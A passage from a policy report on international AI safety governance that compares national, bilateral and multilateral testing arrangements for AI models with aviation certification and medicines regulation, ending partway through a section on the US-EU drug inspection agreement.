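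Four days later, Solomon discussed the board with his G7 counterparts. He said it would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended. That would make it very different from Carney's template, the Financial Stability Board, which is a committee that issues recommendations. A testing body would need staff, secure computers and, above all, early access to models from developers whose own government might object. When reporters asked on 3 December whether the board would definitely go ahead, Solomon did not answer directly (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). He said Canada wanted something "very quickly" and was working with its allies.

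Britain did not sign the Call, but its prime minister promised to bring together initiatives like it. Burnham (2026) said he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 in *PM speech at UNGA*. At the end of November he named the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

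The British AI institute is supposed to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If they accept the draft as their starting point, Britain will gain the same influence over a multilateral standard that the first governments in a bilateral agreement gain over those that join later. G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

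### Whether the talks would take too long

The first objection to a multilateral system is that it could be too slow to set up. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the IAIO within six months of a global summit. Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and nearly three years later the signatories of the Call were still asking them to explore the idea. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa* reported that Burnham himself admitted safety measures can't wait for the Manchester summit. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) says that a central body could be brittle as well as slow, and that being stuck with a badly designed one might be worse than having many separate arrangements.

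Supporters reply that governments can settle who joins, who votes and who inspects, then leave the details of the tests to experts who can update them without another treaty. Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies and, for urgent risks, starting with a smaller group of governments. Trager and colleagues would also allow a small group to start, with the intention of expanding. Supporters of bilateral agreements would begin with a few governments too, so the two sides differ mainly on whether the founders should set the terms of entry for everyone else at the beginning. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later.

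Burnham responds with the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 and smaller groups agreed on principles quickly and each government applied them "in a way that was right for them". This is good evidence that large groups can act quickly, though in this case they acted after the damage had started. It is weaker evidence for common testing, because two governments can apply the same principle in different ways and produce results that neither can use.

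### Whether the rules would be too weak

A large group may also reach agreement quickly by settling for the little that its least willing member will accept. The IAIO's standards are minimums, so a country could keep stricter rules for its own developers, but those rules would do little about a dangerous model from a country that only just meets the minimum.

Trade measures are a better reply because they make it costly to stay out. Thompson and Verdier's model shows how this changes the bargaining. In the earlier example, where the five partners needed 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 and each negotiation cost 5, a single agreement was the most expensive choice at 45. If staying outside costs each partner 7, four of them will join for nothing and the fifth needs only 1. A single agreement that offers 1 to everyone then costs 10, compared with 26 for five separate agreements and 11 for the mixture. The founders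 no longer need large concessions or weak rules to win over the reluctant partner. The calculation leaves out what the trade measures cost the founders, which could be a great deal.

The FATF, which sets rules against money laundering, is an encouraging example. Ho and colleagues note that many countries follow its standards without being full members because they think it is in their own interest.

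The threat is much less convincing against a country that the members can't do without. If the governments that signed the Call banned AI from uncertified countries, and the United States refused certification, their own companies and hospitals would lose some of the best models available. A refusal is a real possibility, since President Trump told the UN that the United States rejects global control of AI. Members could start with a milder condition, such as an independent evaluation before a developer can sell a model in any of their markets. Whether American developers would agree probably depends on how many large economies insist on it together.

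Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a red flag when Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government to relax competition law so that companies could work together on safety. He feared that a few Silicon Valley companies would set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reported. An international body could reduce that danger by giving governments and smaller developers a say. But it would need technical advice, and many of the people best able to provide it work for the companies Gomez is worried about.

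## The case for national control first

Supporters of putting national control first make two separate arguments. The first, based on sovereignty and security, is that a government should test its own companies' models and repair its own computer systems before a foreign body sees those models, and should not bind itself to global rules. The second is that AI models differ so much from reactors, aircraft and drugs that regulation of those fields is a poor guide to cooperation on AI. The Trump administration relies mainly on the first argument, while the second also appeals to people who don't object to global rules in principle.

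### The American position in 2026

On 19 November, President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said some bad elements needed careful management. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he had told the UN in September that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. So Trump accepts some supervision of AI, as long as American officials do it under American law.

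Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in New Delhi in February that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. In his view, international efforts on AI tend either to be symbolic or to sacrifice self-determination.

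Kratsios used nuclear power as a warning, describing it as a source of abundance that the world abandoned for decades, whereas supporters of a multilateral system often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. But national regulators license reactors, so Kratsios's example counts more against heavy regulation in general than against international rules.

The American position also depends on how dangerous AI is. At the UN, Trump compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to people who warn about global warming (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). If the risks are as small as he thinks, the case for shared rules is much weaker. In the earlier example of a flawed model, a delay that cost 10 prevented expected harm of 60. If the expected harm were only 8, the delay would be a mistake even if all 20 countries shared the cost.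 Better tests could narrow this disagreement, so both sides have a reason to want them.

### Why a government would want to go first

The security argument, by contrast, is stronger if the models are dangerous. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in hospital software. Whoever tests the model first learns about the flaws first. If that is a foreign institute, a list of the flaws will be on foreign computers while American hospitals are still running the faulty software. American officials who test the model first can arrange repairs before sharing it.

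A US official gave roughly this reason for the September request to withhold models from Britain. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that the developers were American companies.

The executive order of June 2026 combines testing with repairs. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm what they found and distribute patches. It also told the agency that protects civilian government networks to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves.

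This is a good argument for a delay in sharing, but not for a permanent refusal. British hospitals probably use much of the same software, and the United States gains if its allies install the patches too. A rule that the home government goes first would also be easy to follow, because a developer usually has only one home government. But countries without a leading developer would always have to wait.

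Kratsios offered those countries a different kind of sovereignty. He admitted that no country can realistically build everything itself, and advised governments to buy American AI and run it on infrastructure they own while their own companies catch up. A government that took his advice would control its data centres and data, but would still depend for the newest models on American companies and what the US government allows them to export.

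### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The American testing framework could have been much stricter. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, an earlier draft of Trump's order gave the government 90 days to review a model, and officials had discussed making government approval mandatory. Trump put off signing in May because he disliked parts of the order and worried it would hurt the United States in its race with China. The version he signed on 2 June made participation voluntary and cut the review to at most 30 days.

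A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, and the administration arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Under the order, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get a model early and can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days with a model come before the trusted partners get access, so the government may see the model well over a month before the public does. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

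Almost everything else about the framework is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) said the testing metrics were also undisclosed. The tests cover only hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), so evaluations of biological and chemical risks remain with the US AI institute.

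Most US critics of the framework have not asked for global rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the threshold covers too few models, or the review is too short. It adds that gathering sensitive details of models in government systems could create a target for attackers. The same danger makes officials reluctant to share those details with foreign partners.

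Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more worried about politics. He told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies it had fallen out with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, because at present nobody can properly assess who qualifies. A foreign institute therefore cannot find out whether it could become a trusted partner.

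It is also unclear how voluntary the framework will be in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That could make developers reluctant to stay out of the framework.

The administration has since moved towards somewhat more supervision, so national control could become quite strict. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, audits and evaluations by third parties (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Five days later Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reports from developers (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*,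 2026). It has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

### Whether AI is too different from reactors, aircraft and drugs

The second argument for national control first is that regulators of the older products have something stable to test, and AI institutes do not.

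Once an aviation regulator has approved a design, the manufacturer needs further approval before making a major change. An AI developer can change how a model behaves in an afternoon by training it a little more, rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools. If Canada accepted a British test result, Canadians could be using a noticeably different model within days.

Another difference is that AI models can be copied. Regulators can ground an aircraft or recall a drug, but nobody can recall an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded it. Anyone with a copy and some technical skill can also remove the model's safeguards through further training.

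A drug regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions, but people use the same AI model to write letters, find software flaws and ask about a rash. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on how people use the model. A persuasive email can be marketing or part of a fraud, and a model given only the request to write it often can't distinguish the two. Kratsios similarly prefers rules for each sector and use. If they are right, a certificate for a model as a whole would mean little in any country.

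Finally, AI has no agreed pass mark. Aircraft designers aim to keep any failure that could bring down an airliner rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Governments have no comparable figure for how many hacking challenges a model may solve before it is too dangerous to release. The American framework doesn't include one either, at least in public. Its classified threshold determines which models the government will examine, and the order sets out no response to alarming results.

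Only some of these differences favour national control. The ease of copying models is, if anything, a reason to test thoroughly before release and share the results, because a downloadable model can reach every country within a day. Frequent updates and the lack of a pass mark are as much a problem for a national regulator as for an international one. But a government acting alone can at least correct a bad test within a week, while ten governments bound by a common standard would have to renegotiate it.

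### What the older regulators started with

Supporters of cooperation can reply that the older fields didn't start with agreed measures either. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe, but it did not require them to show that the drug works until 1962. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, almost 30 years after the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened. One goal is that a plant should raise a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death by no more than 0.1 per cent, a limit regulators could agree on only after decades of licensing reactors.

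Aircraft and medicines are not entirely fixed once approved, either. Airlines install new software, and doctors prescribe drugs for conditions the regulator never considered. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in 2023 that governments oversee general-purpose AI models much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees the riskiest medical devices. Regulators would check a model at several points in its life, and the developer would have to prove it was safe.

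The reply is convincing about pass marks but less so about time. Congress took 24 years to add a requirement for effectiveness to the one for safety, while AI developers release new models every few months. The American examples also give some support to the case for national control first, since a national regulator worked out the measures under national law. They suggest that governments should start building their own capacity early, but not that they should finish before they cooperate. The British and American AI institutes were only about a year old when they published their first joint test.

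### Which forms of cooperation remain

Putting national control first leaves room for a fair amount of cooperation. At the summit where Kratsios rejected global governance, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing India's Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier.

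On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump's APEC speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Five of the partners (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) also belong to the network of AI institutes. Kratsios said he hoped that the pursuit of national AI capacity would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy", so his view has much in common with the case for bilateral agreements.

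Warnings about incidents are probably the easiest thing to share. In September, Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks, which a government can do without giving up control of any decision. Clayton's reporting system is meant for American companies and agencies, but it would also give American officials more to pass on. Trump even called for cooperation with China on AI when he met President Xi in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, though EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account.

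Mutual recognition and common binding standards do not fit this view, because under either one a government can no longer decide entirely for itself. An international body that certified the American regulator would be even less welcome. Reliance is the difficult case, because the United States would keep the final decision but would need to know how Britain had run a test before giving weight to it. Britain would reasonably expect the same in return, but the Americans have classified their benchmark.

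## Do agreements between pairs grow into a wider system? Aircraft certification and medicines standards

Supporters of bilateral agreements expect other governments to join once one works well. Critics fear that the first partners will be content to leave everyone else out. International cooperation developed in opposite orders in aviation and medicines. Governments signed a worldwide aviation treaty in 1944, then relied on bilateral agreements for the detailed work. Medicines regulators from three rich regions began writing standards among themselves in 1990 and admitted others later.

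### A duty to recognise certificates

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A certificate of airworthiness covers a single aircraft and confirms that it matches an approved design and is fit to fly.

In 1944 in Chicago, 52 governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which created ICAO. They wanted aircraft to cross borders without a new inspection in every country. Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards", as quoted in South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*. ICAO adopted the standards for aircraft in 1949 as Annex 8 to the Convention. They are broad, and each government that approves designs writes its own detailed code to meet them. A government that departs from a standard must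 notify ICAO.

Article 33 therefore makes mutual recognition conditional, but the Convention gave members no routine way to check the condition. A 2006 ICAO conference paper noted that many governments recognised certificates out of mutual trust, and said they should verify that the condition was met.

### Why governments still needed bilateral agreements

Under Article 33, an airliner registered in Spain can land in Boston on its Spanish certificate. But if an American airline buys the same model and registers it in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to issue the certificate of airworthiness, and it can do that only for a design it has approved. Article 33 covers certificates for individual aircraft and licences for crew, so it doesn't oblige the FAA to accept a European type certificate.

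Exporters therefore needed a separate agreement, and some had one before Chicago. The United States and Canada exchanged notes in 1929 on accepting airworthiness certificates for imported aircraft. The United States later made separate agreements with several European countries. An agreement with the European Union replaced these in 2011, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now deals with the FAA on behalf of all EU members.

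When a regulator approves a design that a foreign regulator has already approved, the second approval is called validation. The US–EU agreement is mostly about how much of the first regulator's work the second may repeat.

### How an Airbus gets American approval

The Airbus A321XLR is a long-range version of an existing airliner. On 16 September 2019, Airbus applied to add it to an American type certificate. EASA had to certify the design, and the FAA had to validate it.

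FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* describes three routes. The current version took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. Airbus applied under an earlier version, but the current one shows how the system is supposed to work.

| Route | What it covers | What the importing regulator does | Time limits |
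|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repair designs, equipment approved to a common standard | Nothing, and the company doesn't apply | None needed |
| Streamlined validation | "Basic" projects that need a new or revised certificate | Checks that the application is complete and issues its own certificate | 15 working days for a design change, 20 for a type certificate |
| Technical validation | "Non-Basic" projects, including new airliners, new technology and new special conditions | Examines selected points and relies on the exporting regulator for the rest | 10 working days to acknowledge the application, 30 to request missing information |

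In the terms of the car example, acceptance is mutual recognition, while technical validation is closer to reliance.

The exporting regulator chooses the route after checking the manufacturer's own proposal. If the importing regulator disagrees, it can mark the case for later review, but it has to follow the chosen route in the meantime. So the exporting regulator largely decides how closely the importing one examines its work. Few governments would agree to that with a partner they didn't know well.

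The XLR's rear fuel tank was enough to require technical validation. It sits directly under the cabin floor, in space that would otherwise hold luggage, and the aircraft's outer skin forms part of its walls. American rules required any insulation in the lower fuselage to resist flames but did not require manufacturers to install it, and Airbus had left it out around the tank. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2022) closed this gap with a special condition, a rule for a design feature that existing rules don't cover. It required the lower half of the fuselage along the tank to resist fire as well as approved insulation would. Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, had asked for a different fire standard, and the FAA explained why it disagreed.

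A second special condition required Airbus to show that fuel vapour would not explode inside the tank while a fire burned outside it. The FAA would accept five minutes of protection, because its studies had found that holding back a fire for about that long greatly improves passengers' chances of survival. A member of the public wanted Airbus to eliminate any possibility of ignition, but the FAA replied in its *Special Conditions* (2024) that existing aircraft could not meet such a standard.

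EASA had already written its own special condition on the same danger, and the FAA described the two as consistent. Some of the work was duplicated, but the FAA published its proposal and answered objections, so Americans could challenge a rule that would protect them. If the FAA had accepted the European condition instead, they would have had to take their objections to EASA in Cologne.

For everything else, the procedures limit what the importing regulator can examine. It lists the points it wants to examine in a work plan, which its managers have to approve. Every point must fall under the agreed criteria, and the exporting regulator is supposed to challenge any that don't. The importing regulator also needs a reason to read a test report, such as a new problem or a past accident involving a similar design. Its pilots may fly the aircraft to get to know it, but not to repeat the exporting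 regulator's tests.

For every point outside the plan, EASA checks the design against American rules on the FAA's behalf. It then sends the FAA a statement that the design complies, and the FAA issues its own approval. EASA certified the XLR with one type of engine on 19 July 2024 (Airbus, 2024). The FAA followed 75 days later, on 2 October (Air Data News, *Airbus A321XLR was certified by the FAA in October*). The version with Pratt & Whitney engines needed a further European approval, which it received in February 2025 (Airbus, 2025).

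EASA and the FAA check each other's work mostly afterwards, by auditing a sample of files from their own offices. They can't use an audit to reopen an old approval unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental rules. They also count the hours they spend on each other's aircraft and aim to reduce them. In 2017 they agreed to accept all of each other's repair designs and removed the last restrictions on approved equipment, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017).

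Trust can also decline, as it did after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA and its European counterpart each publish a list of subjects they still want to examine on the other's aircraft. These lists are meant to get shorter, and in 2019 the FAA removed redundant items from its list for European airliners. But in 2022 it added two items, one of them on human factors (how crews interact with the aircraft).

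### Four regulators and six pairs

The regulators of the United States, the EU, Canada and Brazil, where most of the world's airliners are designed, also work as a group. At their annual meeting in Washington in September 2014, they concluded that they needed to cooperate more closely and repeat less of each other's work. A year later they signed a charter for a Certification Management Team.

The members of the Certification Management Team agree on an approach and then write it into their bilateral agreements. The team itself issues no certificates. Four regulators need six agreements to cover every pair. Acceptance, streamlined validation and limited work plans all spread this way after the team's first strategy in 2016, according to its *Collaboration Strategy 2025-2030* (2024). New procedures between the EU and the United States, and between the EU and Canada, followed in 2017. The industry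 association GAMA (2017) called them the first major steps in carrying out the strategy. Transport Canada's *Joint Sectorial Committee on Certification Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap (BER)* sets out the EU and Canada's own plan for the years to 2030.

This is one way bilateral agreements can grow into a wider system without a new treaty. They stay bilateral but become similar. This works partly because EASA acts for the whole EU. If the 27 EU members each made separate agreements with one another and with the other three countries, the 30 governments would need 435 agreements.

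The team has deepened cooperation among its members more than it has added new ones. Its ultimate aim is for members to accept each other's approvals without a technical assessment or a second approval, but in 2024 they admitted that challenges remained. They also ruled out making rules jointly, so each keeps control of its own law. Their plans for the years to 2030 include agreeing on how to verify AI systems built into airliners, which could spare them from reconciling four sets of rules later. In 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to work more closely on approving new technologies, including flight-deck automation, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*. The United States and Canada had a dispute over certification that same year.

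No new member had joined by the time of the 2024 strategy. China has had an aviation safety agreement with the EU since 2020 and certified its own C919 airliner in 2022, but EASA was still examining the aircraft in 2025. So two governments can have a bilateral agreement and still be far from accepting each other's work. The four founders described requests from new aircraft-making countries as a growing demand on their resources, which suggests they were not eager to add members.

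### Auditing governments

The duty in Article 33 applies to all 193 members of ICAO, and most of them don't design airliners. Other countries need to know whether these members supervise their airlines, crews and airports properly. The United States began checking foreign regulators on its own in 1992. ICAO followed with voluntary assessments in 1996 and compulsory audits in 1999, more than half a century after governments had promised to recognise each other's certificates.

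ICAO's auditors examine how a government oversees aviation, much as Trager and colleagues propose for AI. They use a standard set of questions about eight areas, such as aircraft operations and accident investigation. Within those areas they look for eight elements, including adequate laws, qualified staff and the ability to fix known problems. If a government can't show enough evidence on a question, the auditors record a finding, which lowers the government's score. The score is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily.

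The average score worldwide was 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The detailed results for 2022 to 2024, in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, were fairly similar:

| Result, 2022–2024 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Overall | 68.67% |
| Weakest area: accident investigation | 56.05% |
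| Second weakest area: airports and ground aids | 66.38% |
| Weakest element: resolving safety problems | 57.14% |
| Second weakest element: continuing surveillance | 63.07% |
| Third weakest element: qualified technical staff | 63.21% |

Governments seem to find it easier to pass an aviation law than to keep enough inspectors or make an airline fix problems. The same could easily happen with an AI treaty, since a government can copy another country's AI law much faster than it can hire people who know how to test a model.

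Audits sometimes lead to improvements. Nigeria's overall score rose from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026 after ICAO checked its corrections, according to African Pilot (2026). Its score for airports had been 57.5 per cent in 2023, with 53 unsatisfactory answers.

Many scores are probably out of date, however. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that ICAO carried out 20 audits and related checks in 2025 and that seven others were postponed. At 20 a year, covering all 193 members would take almost ten years. The official who took over the programme in 2026 said there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO had made no formal decision. A similar delay would be much worse for AI, because an institute might lose its best testers, or its access to models, within months of a good audit.

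The FAA and EASA accept each other's work based on their own judgement that their systems are "sufficiently compatible", not on these scores. The audits give everyone else a minimum amount of information, but two regulators that want to skip each other's tests have to learn far more.

### How three regions wrote the rules for medicines

In the 1980s, companies that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat tests because each regulator wanted them done differently. In April 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from the three regions met in Brussels and set up the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). Its six founding members were one regulator and one industry association from each region. The companies knew which tests they were repeating, and also stood to save money if the rules became looser.

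The Europeans and Americans bargained, for example, over the length of long-term safety studies in dogs. The Europeans accepted six months, while the Americans wanted twelve. In 1998 ICH settled on nine, with a note that six months was still acceptable in the EU.

A guideline goes through five steps:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry writes a technical document.
2. The members endorse it, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
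3. Each regulator consults the public in its own region, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The regulators adopt the final text.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

Industry helps write the guidelines, but only regulators adopt them. The latest rewrite of the guideline on running clinical trials took a little over five years, from approval of the plan in November 2019 to adoption in January 2025. The EU began applying it that July.

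ICH members agreed on common methods but stopped well short of mutual recognition. In 2000 they also agreed on a common format for applications, so a company can send much the same file to every regulator. Each regulator still reads it and makes its own decision. Companies avoid most repeat testing, and no government has to defend an approval it didn't make.

Other governments started to copy the ICH guidelines long before they could vote on them, because their own drug companies wanted to export and foreign companies already had their data in the ICH format. In October 2015, ICH became an association under Swiss law, changed "Conference" to "Council" in its name, and opened full membership to regulators from the rest of the world. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016, and China and Singapore in 2017. By the mid-2020s it had more than 20 members and even more observers.

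China's membership is encouraging for supporters of a multilateral system, because Chinese and American regulators vote on the same drug guidelines even though China isn't in the network of AI institutes. But drug testing exposes fewer military secrets than AI testing does, and a Chinese drug company that wants American customers has a stronger reason to test in the American way than a Chinese AI company does.

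### How a treaty between inspectors became a looser scheme

Cooperation between drug factory inspectors began with a treaty. In 1970, ten European governments signed the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, under which they would recognise each other's inspections. It grew to 18 members but then couldn't admit any more, because EU law no longer allowed member states to sign agreements of this kind with outside countries on their own.

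In 1995 the inspectors worked around the problem by setting up an informal scheme alongside the treaty. The two together are known as PIC/S. The scheme's members are agencies rather than governments, and they share standards, training and inspection reports without having to accept each other's conclusions. More than 50 agencies now belong, including those of the United States (since 2011) and Japan (since 2014).

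Although members can leave PIC/S easily, joining is hard. Members study an applicant's laws and procedures, visit its offices, and watch its inspectors at work in factories. The American regulator, probably the most powerful in the world, applied in 2005 and took more than five years to get in. The scheme also reassesses existing members.

This complicates the advice of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom to start with a few keen members and strict rules, then admit others one at a time. PIC/S was strict about competence and admitted agencies one at a time, but it grew mostly after the inspectors had set up a scheme that did not require members to accept each other's inspections. Some members have since added that requirement in separate bilateral agreements.

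### Which route widens

Aviation and medicines regulation have developed similar arrangements. Many governments share basic standards, a few pairs of governments work together on more demanding tasks, and each regulator still makes its own final decision on a new airliner or drug. Thompson and Verdier's reasoning supports roughly this combination for AI.

The routes had different drawbacks. Aviation included nearly every country early, so those without an aircraft industry got safe passage for their airlines from the beginning. But the common standards had to be broad enough for all members, and after decades of work the average government still falls short on almost a third of the audit questions that apply to it. The medicines regulators wrote much more detailed standards because only three regions had to agree. But for 25 years, everyone else could adopt those standards without being able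 to vote on them.

Neither history suggests that bilateral agreements stop a wider system from working. Bilateral aviation agreements have existed alongside the Chicago Convention from the start. They may have reduced the pressure to improve it, since the four main aircraft-certifying regulators already get most of what they need from each other. But the group that ICAO set up in 2026 to recommend changes to its audits includes people from all four places, so the four have not lost interest in the wider system.

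A small group doesn't widen automatically, either. ICH and PIC/S grew when they had published entry conditions that an outsider could meet if it did enough work, and when joining helped exporters. The Certification Management Team has kept the same four members. If Britain and the United States, or Britain and Canada, want their AI agreements to take in more members, they could write down at the start what a third institute would have to show. Otherwise, the founders will have to agree on the conditions later, when they may have become used to working without anyone else.

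The AI institutes share some methods but have no duty to recognise each other's results, so they resemble ICH in the early 1990s more than aviation in 1944. A guideline that took five years to agree would be useless for most AI tests, because the models it was written for would no longer be in use. The institutes could still use this slower process for things that change less often, such as how to report uncertainty, and update the tests without a vote.

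### Rules that someone else wrote

Governments that join late complain that they have to accept standards written for other countries' industries and conditions. They have good grounds for this at ICH, where a regulator must take part as an observer, send experts to working groups, and apply three basic guidelines that existing members have settled before it can become a member. The founders also have permanent seats on the management committee, while most newer members have to be elected.

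At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in 2001, participants worried that the ICH standards would push small local manufacturers out of business. If a factory making a cheap, essential drug closes because it can't remove a trace impurity, losing the drug may harm patients more than the impurity did.

The strongest case for the complaint that I would point to is the weather.

Under ICH's original guideline on shelf life, companies store a drug at 25°C and 60 per cent humidity to see how long it lasts. These conditions suit Europe, Japan and most of the United States. In 2003 ICH adopted a guideline for hotter countries, with storage at 30°C and 65 per cent humidity. Southeast Asian governments thought this was too dry for their climate and chose 75 per cent. ICH withdrew the 2003 guideline in 2006 and left the choice of conditions for hotter countries to the World Health Organization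 and the regions concerned.

The Southeast Asian governments got the outcome they wanted without a vote because ICH could not make them use a standard that didn't fit. A government is less able to refuse if its exports depend on meeting the standard, or if it lacks experts who can show what is wrong with the standard. Membership helps with new guidelines, since all member regulators can now work on them, but it does little about the old ones that a new member had to apply to join.

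AI tests could have the same flaw as the shelf-life rule. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests may work well in English but fail to show how the model responds in Swahili. Kenya's institute would be well placed to notice this, provided the other members consult it before they settle the method.

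## Can one government rely on another's tests? Drug factory inspections and the Boeing 737 MAX

A well-designed drug can still harm patients if the factory contaminates it or puts the wrong dose in the tablets, so regulators inspect factories as well as reviewing drugs. They check that factories follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules on matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and the testing of each batch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European regulators used to inspect some of the same factories in the same year, even those with strong records, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023).

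The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to use each other's inspections of drug factories, but didn't start until 2017. Regulators in other countries had relied on the American review of Boeing's aircraft for decades. They began to question how good that review had been after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

### The first attempt

The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU covered six areas: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug factory inspections. For drug factories, a three-year transition began on 1 December 1998. The FDA was to judge whether the inspection system in each of the 15 EU member states was equivalent to its own, and the Europeans were to judge the FDA. After that, each side would normally endorse the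 other's inspection reports. The FDA wrote in the Federal Register (1998) that it expected to need fewer foreign inspections as a result.

The transition ended on 30 November 2001, but the two sides had still not begun to accept each other's inspections. The European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) recorded "little activity" since then. The FDA had received several requests for a programme to evaluate the member states, the latest in March 2003, and still seemed to be considering one. The only part in operation was a system for warning each other about dangerous products.

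Other countries were satisfied with European inspections. By 2004 the EU had similar agreements in operation with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. Some had also been slow. Canada and the EU completed their transition, but it took just over four years instead of the planned 18 months.

### Why the FDA held back

One practical difficulty was deciding whether a country's system was equivalent. The agreement listed about 30 criteria, including legal powers, training and "appropriate staffing and resources". By August 1999 the FDA had a plan for the assessments but had not decided how to apply the criteria, according to *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. It hadn't specified, for example, how many inspectors would be appropriate, or which features of the FDA's own system a European country's system would also need. FDA officials intended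 to work this out while assessing the first few countries. The auditors wanted a clear method in advance, so that the FDA would judge all 15 countries in the same way.

The FDA had also started late. GAO reported in February 1999 that the agency's plan for the assessments had been due by about July 1998, but staff had begun work on it only in January 1999 because they were busy with other parts of the agreement.

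The assessments were expensive too. The FDA expected to spend about $10 million and 125 years of staff time by the end of the first year of full operation. It had already spent roughly $3 million on negotiations and preparation. That estimate relied partly on staff members' memories, because the FDA didn't record how long they worked on the agreement.

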